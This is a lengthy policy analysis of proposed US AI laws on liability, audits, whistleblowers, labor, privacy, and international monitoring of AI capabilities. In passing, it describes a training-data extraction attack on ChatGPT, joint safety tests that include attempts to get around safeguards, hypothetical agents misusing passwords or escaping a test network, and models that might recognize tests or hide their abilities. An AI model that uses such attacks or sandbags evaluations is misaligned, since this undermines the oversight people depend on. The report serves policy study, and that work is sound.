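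Under the AI LEAD Act, compliance with a safety rule would count as evidence that a product was not defective, but a court could still find that it was. Breaking the rule would establish that the product was defective. Both effects cover only the risk the rule addresses, so testing whether a model gives help with pathogens would not protect the developer in a case about a deleted database. The EU directive is similar. Under pure strict liability, which the CLAIM Act draft appears to propose, compliance would be no defense because the developer would be liable however careful it had been.

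A safe harbor protects a company only if it does something in return. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would shield AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish their models' specifications. The professional would remain responsible for checking the output, according to PYMNTS. This makes sense for a doctor, who can compare an AI diagnosis with the patient's symptoms, but it would not help the supplier, who had no output to check.

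California considered a safe harbor for audited models and dropped it. In an earlier version of Senate Bill 813, certification by a private body would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, as BillTrack50 notes. A victim would have needed strong enough evidence to overcome that presumption. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law does not require companies to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability.

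The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. But the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating auditors, and in the meantime developers may gain little in court from an audit. Even later, the word "relevant" would let a victim use a critical audit to show that the developer was not careful, just as the developer could use a clean one in its defense. A company that expected criticism could avoid the audit.

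Test results raise the same problem, because they can prove what a developer knew. To win a claim of inadequate warnings under the AI LEAD Act, the supplier would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The finding that the agent used stray passwords in 2 of every 100 runs would be strong evidence of that. If the developer had never run the test, the supplier would need experts to argue that a careful company would have run it. Florida's complaint already accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal warnings.

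Compulsory government testing would make it harder for developers to avoid learning about problems. Once the agency had sent a company a report on the password problem, the company could no longer claim ignorance. The supplier would still need to obtain the report. The FRONTIER Act would exempt full audit reports from public-records requests, although a court might order the developer to produce its copy. Congress could settle this by letting victims use official test results in court while barring the use of near-miss reports that developers file promptly. Federal courts already treat repairs similarly. A victim generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove it was careless before, so the company can fix the product without strengthening the case against it.

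## Which protections for workers and for privacy belong in the law?

Sometimes only a developer's staff know about a danger, so there is a strong case for protecting whistleblowers in the law that creates a testing agency. That law would also have to limit what officials may do with the personal data they see. Rules on firing by software and help for people who lose work to AI have less to do with testing models, and the Labor Department already does similar work. The FRONTIER Act deals with little of this. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists nine sections, none on whistleblowers or jobs.

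### Staff who report a danger

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report law-breaking, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

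The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa), Chris Coons (D-Delaware) and four other senators, would go further. It would bar employers from punishing workers who report AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

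The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft discussed earlier, defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. Bullock calls this a serious defect, since state laws, including California's, already protect people who report law-breaking. The draft also mentions disclosures under a statute for federal employees that covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A private employee could argue that the draft adopts that standard, but the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, mentions only reports of law-breaking.

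Suppose a security engineer at the imagined company discovers in April that the agents in its hacking tests could reach the open internet through a flaw in the test network. Her manager keeps the tests running because a repair would delay the release by three weeks. She tells the Commerce Department, and the company fires her on 1 May. No law required the company to seal its test network, so she has not reported a violation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned the government might likewise have had no protection.

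| Law or bill | Would it protect the engineer? |
|---|---|
| Grassley's bill | Yes, if she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific |
| June draft | Probably not, unless the company also broke its own safety framework, which the draft would make illegal |
| California's general whistleblower law | Probably not, because she reported no violation |
| California SB 53 | Only if the danger was catastrophic and managing such risks was part of her job |
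| New York's whistleblower law | Probably, if she worked there |

Under Grassley's bill, a whistleblower would first complain to the Labor Department. If she filed on 15 May and the department had not made a final decision by 11 November, 180 days later, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she could get her job back, along with twice her lost pay with interest and her legal costs. If she earned $400,000 a year and won after 18 months without pay, twice her lost pay would be $1.2 million before interest. The company takes in that much in about four hours, so the remedy would protect her more than it would deter the company.

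Retaliation is also hard to prove. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Grassley's bill would adopt a rule from aviation law that helps workers in such disputes. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker without it.

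The bill would not have fully protected Kokotajlo, because it covers reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company who can act on them, but not warnings to the public or the press. It also does not name outside evaluators as recipients, although two of the employees OpenAI fired in October believe they were fired for their contact with evaluators. Congress could add licensed auditors to the list of recipients. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, supports the bill but notes that its coverage does not extend beyond former employees and independent contractors.

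A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts, so if the engineer's report included confidential details of the test network, her employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and the bill didn't protect her. A sentence extending the 2016 protection to reports of danger would remove that doubt.

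Companies might object that "substantial and specific" is too vague, and that an employee who loses an argument over a launch could call the launch a danger. But courts have some experience with the phrase. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, which concerned a Park Police chief who had warned of staff shortages, a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm might be. A general fear of superintelligence would probably fail that test, but the engineer's warning about a particular flaw might pass. The bill's reach may be harder to defend, because it covers nearly any employer and most kinds of AI. A hospital could face a claim over its scheduling software.

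Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress always tries to pass. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley also tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent in late September. That bill was still pending in November and expires with this Congress on 3 January. Trahan's office had told Bullock that it might fix the June draft's whistleblower section, but the July bill did not cover whistleblowers.

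### Workers whom software manages or dismisses

In 2026 California banned employers from using AI alone to fire workers. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would apply to even the most harmless tools.

The word "alone" is difficult to apply. A delivery company's software might rank 400 drivers and recommend dismissing the bottom 20, and a manager might approve all 20 dismissals in ten minutes, or 30 seconds each. The manager would have made the final decisions with hardly any review, so it is unclear whether the software decided alone.

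European courts have already faced this question, because the EU's data protection law restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a case that drivers brought against Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that the company's human checks on some dismissals were little more than symbolic. An American law could avoid years of argument over what counts as a real review by requiring the reviewer to look at evidence other than the score, consider the worker's reply and have the authority to overrule the software.

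A review is useful even if, as employers can argue, human managers are biased too and software at least applies the same standard to everyone. A consistent standard can still be unfair. If the software penalizes drivers for slow deliveries without allowing for hilly routes, it will make the same mistake every day, and a review gives the worker a chance to point that out.

A frontier testing agency could do little about any of this. The delivery company's ranking software probably took far less than 10^26 operations to train, and its danger depends on how managers use it. The FRONTIER Act would not override state laws such as California's ban.

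### People whose jobs AI may remove

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, a large payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age. They compared workers within the same firm to avoid blaming AI for a company's general troubles. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

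Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that the gap had reached 19 percent. These young workers had 81 jobs for every 100 they would have had if they had kept pace with their peers. This does not mean that 19 percent of them lost a job. AI may not explain the whole gap, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. But the 2025 results held when the economists left out technology firms, which weakens the case that those cuts explain the gap.

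Wu, by contrast, found no spike in unemployment among graduates, but both findings can be right. Suppose 15 of every 100 young graduates would normally work in the most exposed occupations. A 19 percent gap would mean about three fewer of those jobs. If two of the three graduates took other work or went back to university, unemployment would rise by only one percentage point, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations.

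Other evidence suggests the effect may be real but narrow. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, before companies could hand whole tasks to AI agents. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, covers 285,000 American firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than because they dismissed more.

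That finding matters for the June draft's main labor proposal, which concerns layoffs. Employers must already give 60 days' notice of many large layoffs. If AI was a "substantial factor", the notice would also have to describe the AI, estimate the share of job losses it caused and report any retraining, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, written for employers, advises them to pay more attention to such provisions than to the fight over state law.

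But a company that stops hiring graduates sends no layoff notice, so the proposal would miss much of the change that Hosseini and Lichtinger found. Companies may also be reluctant to blame AI. New York added a question about automation to its own layoff form in March 2025, and in the first months no company answered yes. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a 2025 bill by Hawley and Warner, would capture more of the change in hiring because it would also make large companies report jobs they decided not to fill because of AI.

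The June draft would also have the Labor Department track how people move between jobs in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. Federal surveys would include questions about AI at work, and developers could volunteer anonymized data on how customers use their systems. Each year the department would publish employment forecasts for those occupations two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the true figure should fall inside it about 60 percent of the time. If that happened for only 4 of 15 forecasts instead of about 9, Congress would know not to rely on them.

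To help displaced workers, the draft asks only for a study within 12 months. Its model is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for training and income support for people who lost jobs to imports. The evidence on that program is mixed. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants earned less than similar workers four years later. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared applicants assigned, largely by chance, to lenient or strict officials, and found that those who received help earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because participants in the 2012 evaluation may have had worse prospects to begin with.

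Under an AI version, officials would have to decide who qualifies. They can use import figures to see whether foreign competition hurt a factory, but they would struggle to prove that a particular accountant lost her job because of a chatbot. Paying everyone who loses work, whatever the cause, would remove the need for that proof but cost more. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed that AI companies pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure. Paying $15,000 each to 200,000 people a year would cost $3 billion annually, 30 times the largest budget that Congress has considered for CAISI.

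### What developers collect and expose

Developers hold personal data mainly in the text they use to train models, which includes people's names, addresses and private histories, and in their records of what users type, which can include medical problems or business secrets.

Language models can reproduce some of the text they were trained on. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating it and sometimes produced passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. OpenAI blocked that method, but a tester could try others on each new model.

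Errors and court orders can both expose people's conversations with a chatbot. A bug in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC can act against companies that deceive people about their data or handle it unfairly, and some states have their own privacy laws. The FRONTIER Act would add little privacy protection, because a leak of millions of conversations would not by itself count as a critical safety incident. According to Saxena, the June draft would have left general privacy laws in place, but not California's law on training-data summaries.

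### What the agency itself would see

Most tests before release need no personal data, because a new model has no customers yet and the testers write their own tasks. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives evaluators deep access but no customer data. The risk to privacy is greater when officials demand training data, as the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would allow, or investigate misuse after release.

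Suppose people find a way around the imagined company's safeguards, and officials want to know how often they use it. The company handles 100 million conversations a month. Officials could draw 3,000 at random, and if none showed it, they could rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. To find rarer cases, the company could search all the conversations on its own computers and hand over only the matches. This is data minimization, which means collecting no more than the task needs. But a search that wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 10,000 would still send officials 10,000 innocent conversations a month. Removing names would not fully protect those users, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

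A purpose limit would let officials use the conversations only to judge the safeguards. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies use personal records, but mainly records that they look up by a person's name or number. A folder of flagged conversations might fall outside the Act, so the agency's own law should set the limit.

Staff could also work at a secure site, on computers with no internet connection, and leave without copies. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach to the yearly compliance audit, letting a developer require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The clause lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and public safety as reasons, but not users' privacy. The June draft let developers black out personal information in their published frameworks. The July bill's list of permitted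 redactions for developers' reports omits personal information, though it still allows redactions needed to comply with other laws.

Trade secrets need protection because a few pages on how a company trains its models could be worth a great deal to a competitor. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without permission can already face up to a year in prison. But tight controls can hide problems. An auditor who cannot take notes may struggle to compare what a company said in March with what it did in June. The agency should therefore be able to overrule restrictions that make an audit useless.

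The hardest issue is whether testers may share people's conversations with the police or intelligence agencies. Police normally need a warrant to read messages that an online service stores. They could avoid that requirement if testers collected conversations for safety research and passed them on. The concern would be greater if the NSA ran the tests. Congress could prohibit sharing without a court order, except when someone's life is in immediate danger. Officials would sometimes have to keep evidence of a crime from the police, but the rule would prevent the tests from becoming a way to search people's conversations.

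The law on federal statistics offers a precedent. Agencies that collect data under a promise of statistical use generally may not use it against the people it describes, and an employee who willfully discloses it can go to prison for up to five years. But exceptions can weaken such rules. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration authorities some taxpayers' addresses, relying on the tax privacy law's exception for criminal investigations.

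### One agency or several

The main argument for giving these duties to one agency is expertise. The people who test whether a model helps hackers could also test whether it reveals personal data or treats job applicants unequally, and few other agencies could hire such specialists. The Senate text of the Hawley and Blumenthal bill lists civil liberties and labor markets, along with national security, among the things AI puts at risk. A single agency would also give workers and customers one place to complain.

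Existing agencies may also choose not to act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against job discrimination. In September 2025 it told staff to close complaints based on disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. Biased hiring software often works this way. Workers can still sue, but they must find the evidence themselves. A new agency might not be more willing to act, since the same president could control it.

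The case for dividing the work is that these agencies already have the laws, investigators and local offices. The Labor Department handles complaints under more than 20 whistleblower statutes, and both Grassley's bill and the June draft would send it AI cases. The draft also gives the department most of its labor research and lets it hire up to 20 AI experts. A testing agency with CAISI's budget would have to take people off cyber and biological tests to investigate dismissals. Developers might also be less willing to talk openly about a model with officials who could fine them over a privacy complaint.

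Combining everything in one bill also slows its passage. Saxena notes that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had filed it whole. They split it into 11 bills, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Dropping the worker provisions might speed up a safety law, but it could lose the votes of members who care more about jobs than about catastrophic risk.

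Congress could instead let other agencies have the testers run tests for them. If the EEOC suspected that an employer's chatbot scored older applicants lower, it could ask the testing agency to submit thousands of applications that differed only in the applicant's age. The EEOC would then decide whether the employer had broken the law. These tests would need their own budget, or they would compete with frontier model testing for staff.

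## How would it monitor capabilities together with other countries?

Governments can share test methods at little risk, and a network of ten institutes, including the American and British ones, already shares them. Results, warnings and access to models are harder to share because they can reveal company secrets or what intelligence agencies know. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not published rules for using it. A limit on what AI anyone may build would require checks on chips, data centers and training records. Those checks could catch a large and careless violation, but a determined government could evade each of them.

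### What governments can share

A government can publish the software for running a test without revealing much, and other testers can then check it for mistakes. The test questions are more sensitive, because a developer could train its model on them and a question about pathogens may itself contain dangerous information.

Competitors can learn from test results how good an unreleased model is, and attackers can learn which safeguards fail. A developer that gave CAISI a model in confidence may also object if another government sees the scores.

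A useful incident alert describes what the model did, which systems it entered and how to stop it. Those details could also embarrass the developer, help people sue it and show a rival country where a network is weak. But without alerts, a government may wait as long to hear about an incident as Australia did to hear about the Medicare breach.

Threat intelligence covers who is trying to steal or misuse models, and how. Sharing it can expose an informant or a wiretap, so governments do so mainly with close allies. The United States has a long-standing intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but six of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes don't belong to that partnership.

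Access to a model is the most sensitive thing for countries to share. Thieves could steal the weights from a foreign laboratory that holds them, and a version without filters is itself a hacking tool. The White House's request to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them suggests that rivalry between agencies can hinder sharing even among allies.

### The network of institutes

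The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members took the new name at a meeting in San Diego and Britain became the coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. AISI lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, and the network has no power over developers.

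Its joint tests were mainly meant to find out whether institutes in different countries can measure the same thing in the same way. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that small differences in method could change the results.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around safeguards. Another AI model judged the replies, and people reviewed them too.

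The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. Errors by the judge can distort comparisons between countries. Suppose 5 of 100 replies are unsafe, and the judge catches all 5 but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. It will flag about 10 replies, twice the true number of unsafe ones. An institute using human reviewers might report 5 for the same model.

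The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The participants focused on problems with the methods rather than the models' scores, so the exercise is weak evidence of whether several governments would reach the same verdict on a dangerous model. AISI's list of participants does not include the United States, which had helped lead the first test.

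A joint American and British test shows how far two capable institutes can differ. In December 2024 they published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1, carried out before its full release, in which each institute used its own hacking tasks. On 40 American tasks, o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. On British tasks of apprentice difficulty, o1 solved 36 percent and the best comparison model solved 46 percent. An official who read only one of these results would have thought that o1 was a step up or a step back in hacking, depending on which one they read.

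Luck may explain part of this. Ten percentage points equals only four of the American tasks, and the two institutes may not have compared o1 with the same model. To learn more, each institute could have run the other's tasks with the same tools and token budget. If the scores had then matched, the tasks would have been the cause of the disagreement. Otherwise, the likely causes would have been luck, the software around the model or a difference in the version each institute received. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that the two institutes can also agree on a single report within a week, at least for a Chinese model with public weights.

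### Europe's power to demand answers

The EU's AI Office has enforcement powers that no other member of the network has. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including American models on the European market. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's interface, or request the source code.

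The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer for breaking the rules or refusing access, up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For the imagined company, with average revenue of about $2.7 billion a year, the maximum would be about $80 million.

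The law encourages a gradual start by letting the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before demanding information or access. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission promised that for the first year it would work with companies that had signed the Code of Practice but had not yet carried out every commitment. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

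These powers could help an American agency, because a developer that has to give documents to the EU has less reason to withhold them from the US government. But the AI Office cannot freely forward those documents, because the AI Act protects trade secrets and lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. CAISI is not a regulator, so it may not qualify for such an exchange. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have a stronger case for qualifying.

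### The dialogue with China

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within trade talks, at a round in the United States, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

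Trump and Xi Jinping approved a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents at their Washington summit later that month. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names probably matter little, since both governments describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

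Bessent has suggested that the US-China talks might cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. On 10 November, he said the two countries also expected to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

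The next round was due by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it took place, and neither government is known to have published an outcome. UDN reported beforehand that the two sides had set it for the 27th. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), dated 24 November, still described the round as due that month and argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

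Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

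The incident channel has similar gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

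The Hugging Face attack would probably meet Triolo's threshold if the victim were Chinese, but might not meet Chan's. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but would require each government to admit to more failures by its own companies.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, soon after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Technical staff who exchange minor alerts every month might be more likely to respond in a crisis than ministers who rarely speak. Triolo thinks the AI channel could still be useful in tense periods, depending on how it protects sensitive information.

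### Checking a limit on capability

An agreement to limit AI would require much more than an exchange of warnings, because each country would need to know that the others were obeying it. Nobody can see a model's capability from outside, but inspectors can look for the computing that produced it, since large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. The number of chips needed is the total number of operations in the run divided by 4 × 10^14 and by its length in seconds. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a 100-day run would require roughly the following:

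| Operations in the run | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 3 × 10^26 | 87,000 | 120 megawatts |

The imagined company's run in the last row would draw as much power as about 100,000 American homes, and satellites could find a site of that size. But a run of 10^25 operations, the limit in the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill, would fit in an ordinary data center. A developer could also hide a larger run by spreading it over 300 days on a third of the chips. Newer chips also need less time and power for the same work.

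**Chip counts** would start at the factories. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could register each chip and track its owner. Smugglers could evade this tracking. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. A country can also make its own chips or rent computing power abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed.

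**Data center inspection** could confirm that registered chips are where their owner claims, but it would not easily reveal what they are being used for. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and the two uses look increasingly alike because a model produces huge numbers of answers during reinforcement learning. A developer could also divide a training run among several sites. Companies would resist inspections that showed competitors how they connect their chips, and governments would resist inspections of military sites.

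**Declared training runs** would show inspectors what the chips are supposed to be doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check these declarations. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep a log of each run. Inspectors would take records from a random sample of chips and check that each record came from a declared run, partly by repeating small pieces of the training.

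Inspectors could check a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them, or 3 percent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, there is about a 5 percent chance (0.97^100) that none of the 100 was used in the run. But inspectors will never sample smuggled chips that appear on no register, so the method depends on a complete chip count. The chips would also need secure hardware or software that their owner could not alter.

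Even if inspectors could count computing perfectly, a cap on it would not stop capabilities from growing. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, then after two years a company could stay under a fixed cap and build a model that once would have taken nine times as much computing. To keep capabilities limited, the countries would have to adjust the cap regularly or test the finished models. Inspectors would need to confirm that they had received the right model, which they could do by comparing a digital fingerprint of its weights with one recorded at the end of the declared training run. The tests could take place at a secure site where neither country could copy the weights, but models might still recognize the tests or hide their abilities.

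### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. Each country declares its material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly the amount that could make a bomb.

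AI has no such fixed quantity, because the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. Inspectors can weigh uranium and find traces of it on a wall, but a stolen model fits on a few storage drives, and copying it leaves the original in place. AI chips also have far more legitimate uses than weapons-grade uranium. The comparison with uranium works best for chip production, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of very expensive plants.

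A treaty on AI that covered only declared data centers could miss secret ones, as nuclear inspections did with Iraq's weapons program. Iraq passed routine inspections in the 1980s while running the program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger type of agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places.

The IAEA is also a poor model for the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require either to accept inspections. Arms control between the United States and Russia is a closer parallel. The New START treaty let each side inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. China was never a party to it. New START inspectors also didn't need access to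 private companies' trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more useful on that point, since its inspectors visit commercial factories under rules that let owners protect confidential information.

### Would coordination slow only the countries that comply?

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, asks for tools to verify limits on AI. Critics reply that coordination slows the countries that comply and lets the others catch up.

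The strength of this objection depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose two countries agree not to start any run above 10^26 operations for a year, and one secretly starts a 100-day run on the first day. If inspectors find it after 30 days, the other country can begin its own run about a month behind, but if nobody finds it, the other country may be a year behind. The IAEA schedules inspections on a similar principle. It aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a country could quickly turn that material into a weapon.

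No existing tool has been shown to reliably detect a hidden AI run within 30 days, so the critics have a good case against an agreement to slow down now. Their case against developing the tools is weaker, because that would not require any country to slow down. If the tools failed, governments would know not to rely on them.

Politics may be a larger obstacle than technology. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most America and China can manage. He said America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit that froze their positions would therefore appeal more to Washington than to Beijing. Trump also opposes what he calls "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

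### What the American agency would need first

Triolo says both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for alerting each other. The FRONTIER Act would create this reporting requirement in the United States.

The agency would also need to act on reports at night and on weekends. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, offer a model. Each government must keep an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times, assess urgent reports of disease within 48 hours, and notify the WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an event may be an international emergency. If an AI treaty copied these deadlines, a developer could take 72 hours to report under the FRONTIER Act, and the government could take another 72 to assess the report and send an alert. That total of six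 days is twice as long as the whole attack on Hugging Face, so the most serious cases would need a faster route.

Officials also need clear legal authority to share what companies tell them in confidence. In 2006, Congress let the FTC share confidential files with foreign agencies that promise to protect them and use them for law enforcement. A similar law could let an AI agency send technical details that help another country defend itself, while withholding the developer's training methods. The law should also specify whether a foreign government may use an alert as evidence against the developer, since companies will otherwise write their reports with lawsuits in mind.

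The June draft of the Great American AI Act deals mainly with cooperation among allies. Bullock summarizes its Section 411 as directing NIST and the Energy Department to lead "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments on AI research and technical standards. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, CAISI would also work with allies on building testing facilities and on attacking models to find their weaknesses. It would track rivals' progress and compare their security practices with American ones. The president can open a channel to China without a new statute, but these provisions would not determine what officials may share through it.

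To be useful to its partners, the agency also needs tests they trust, staff with clearances to discuss threats, and permission to share its results. When the White House stopped CAISI from publishing in June, foreign institutes and the American public lost a source of results. Congress could require the agency to give partner institutes its test methods and a summary of each finished evaluation, unless the agency's head explained to the relevant committees why a particular result was too dangerous to share.
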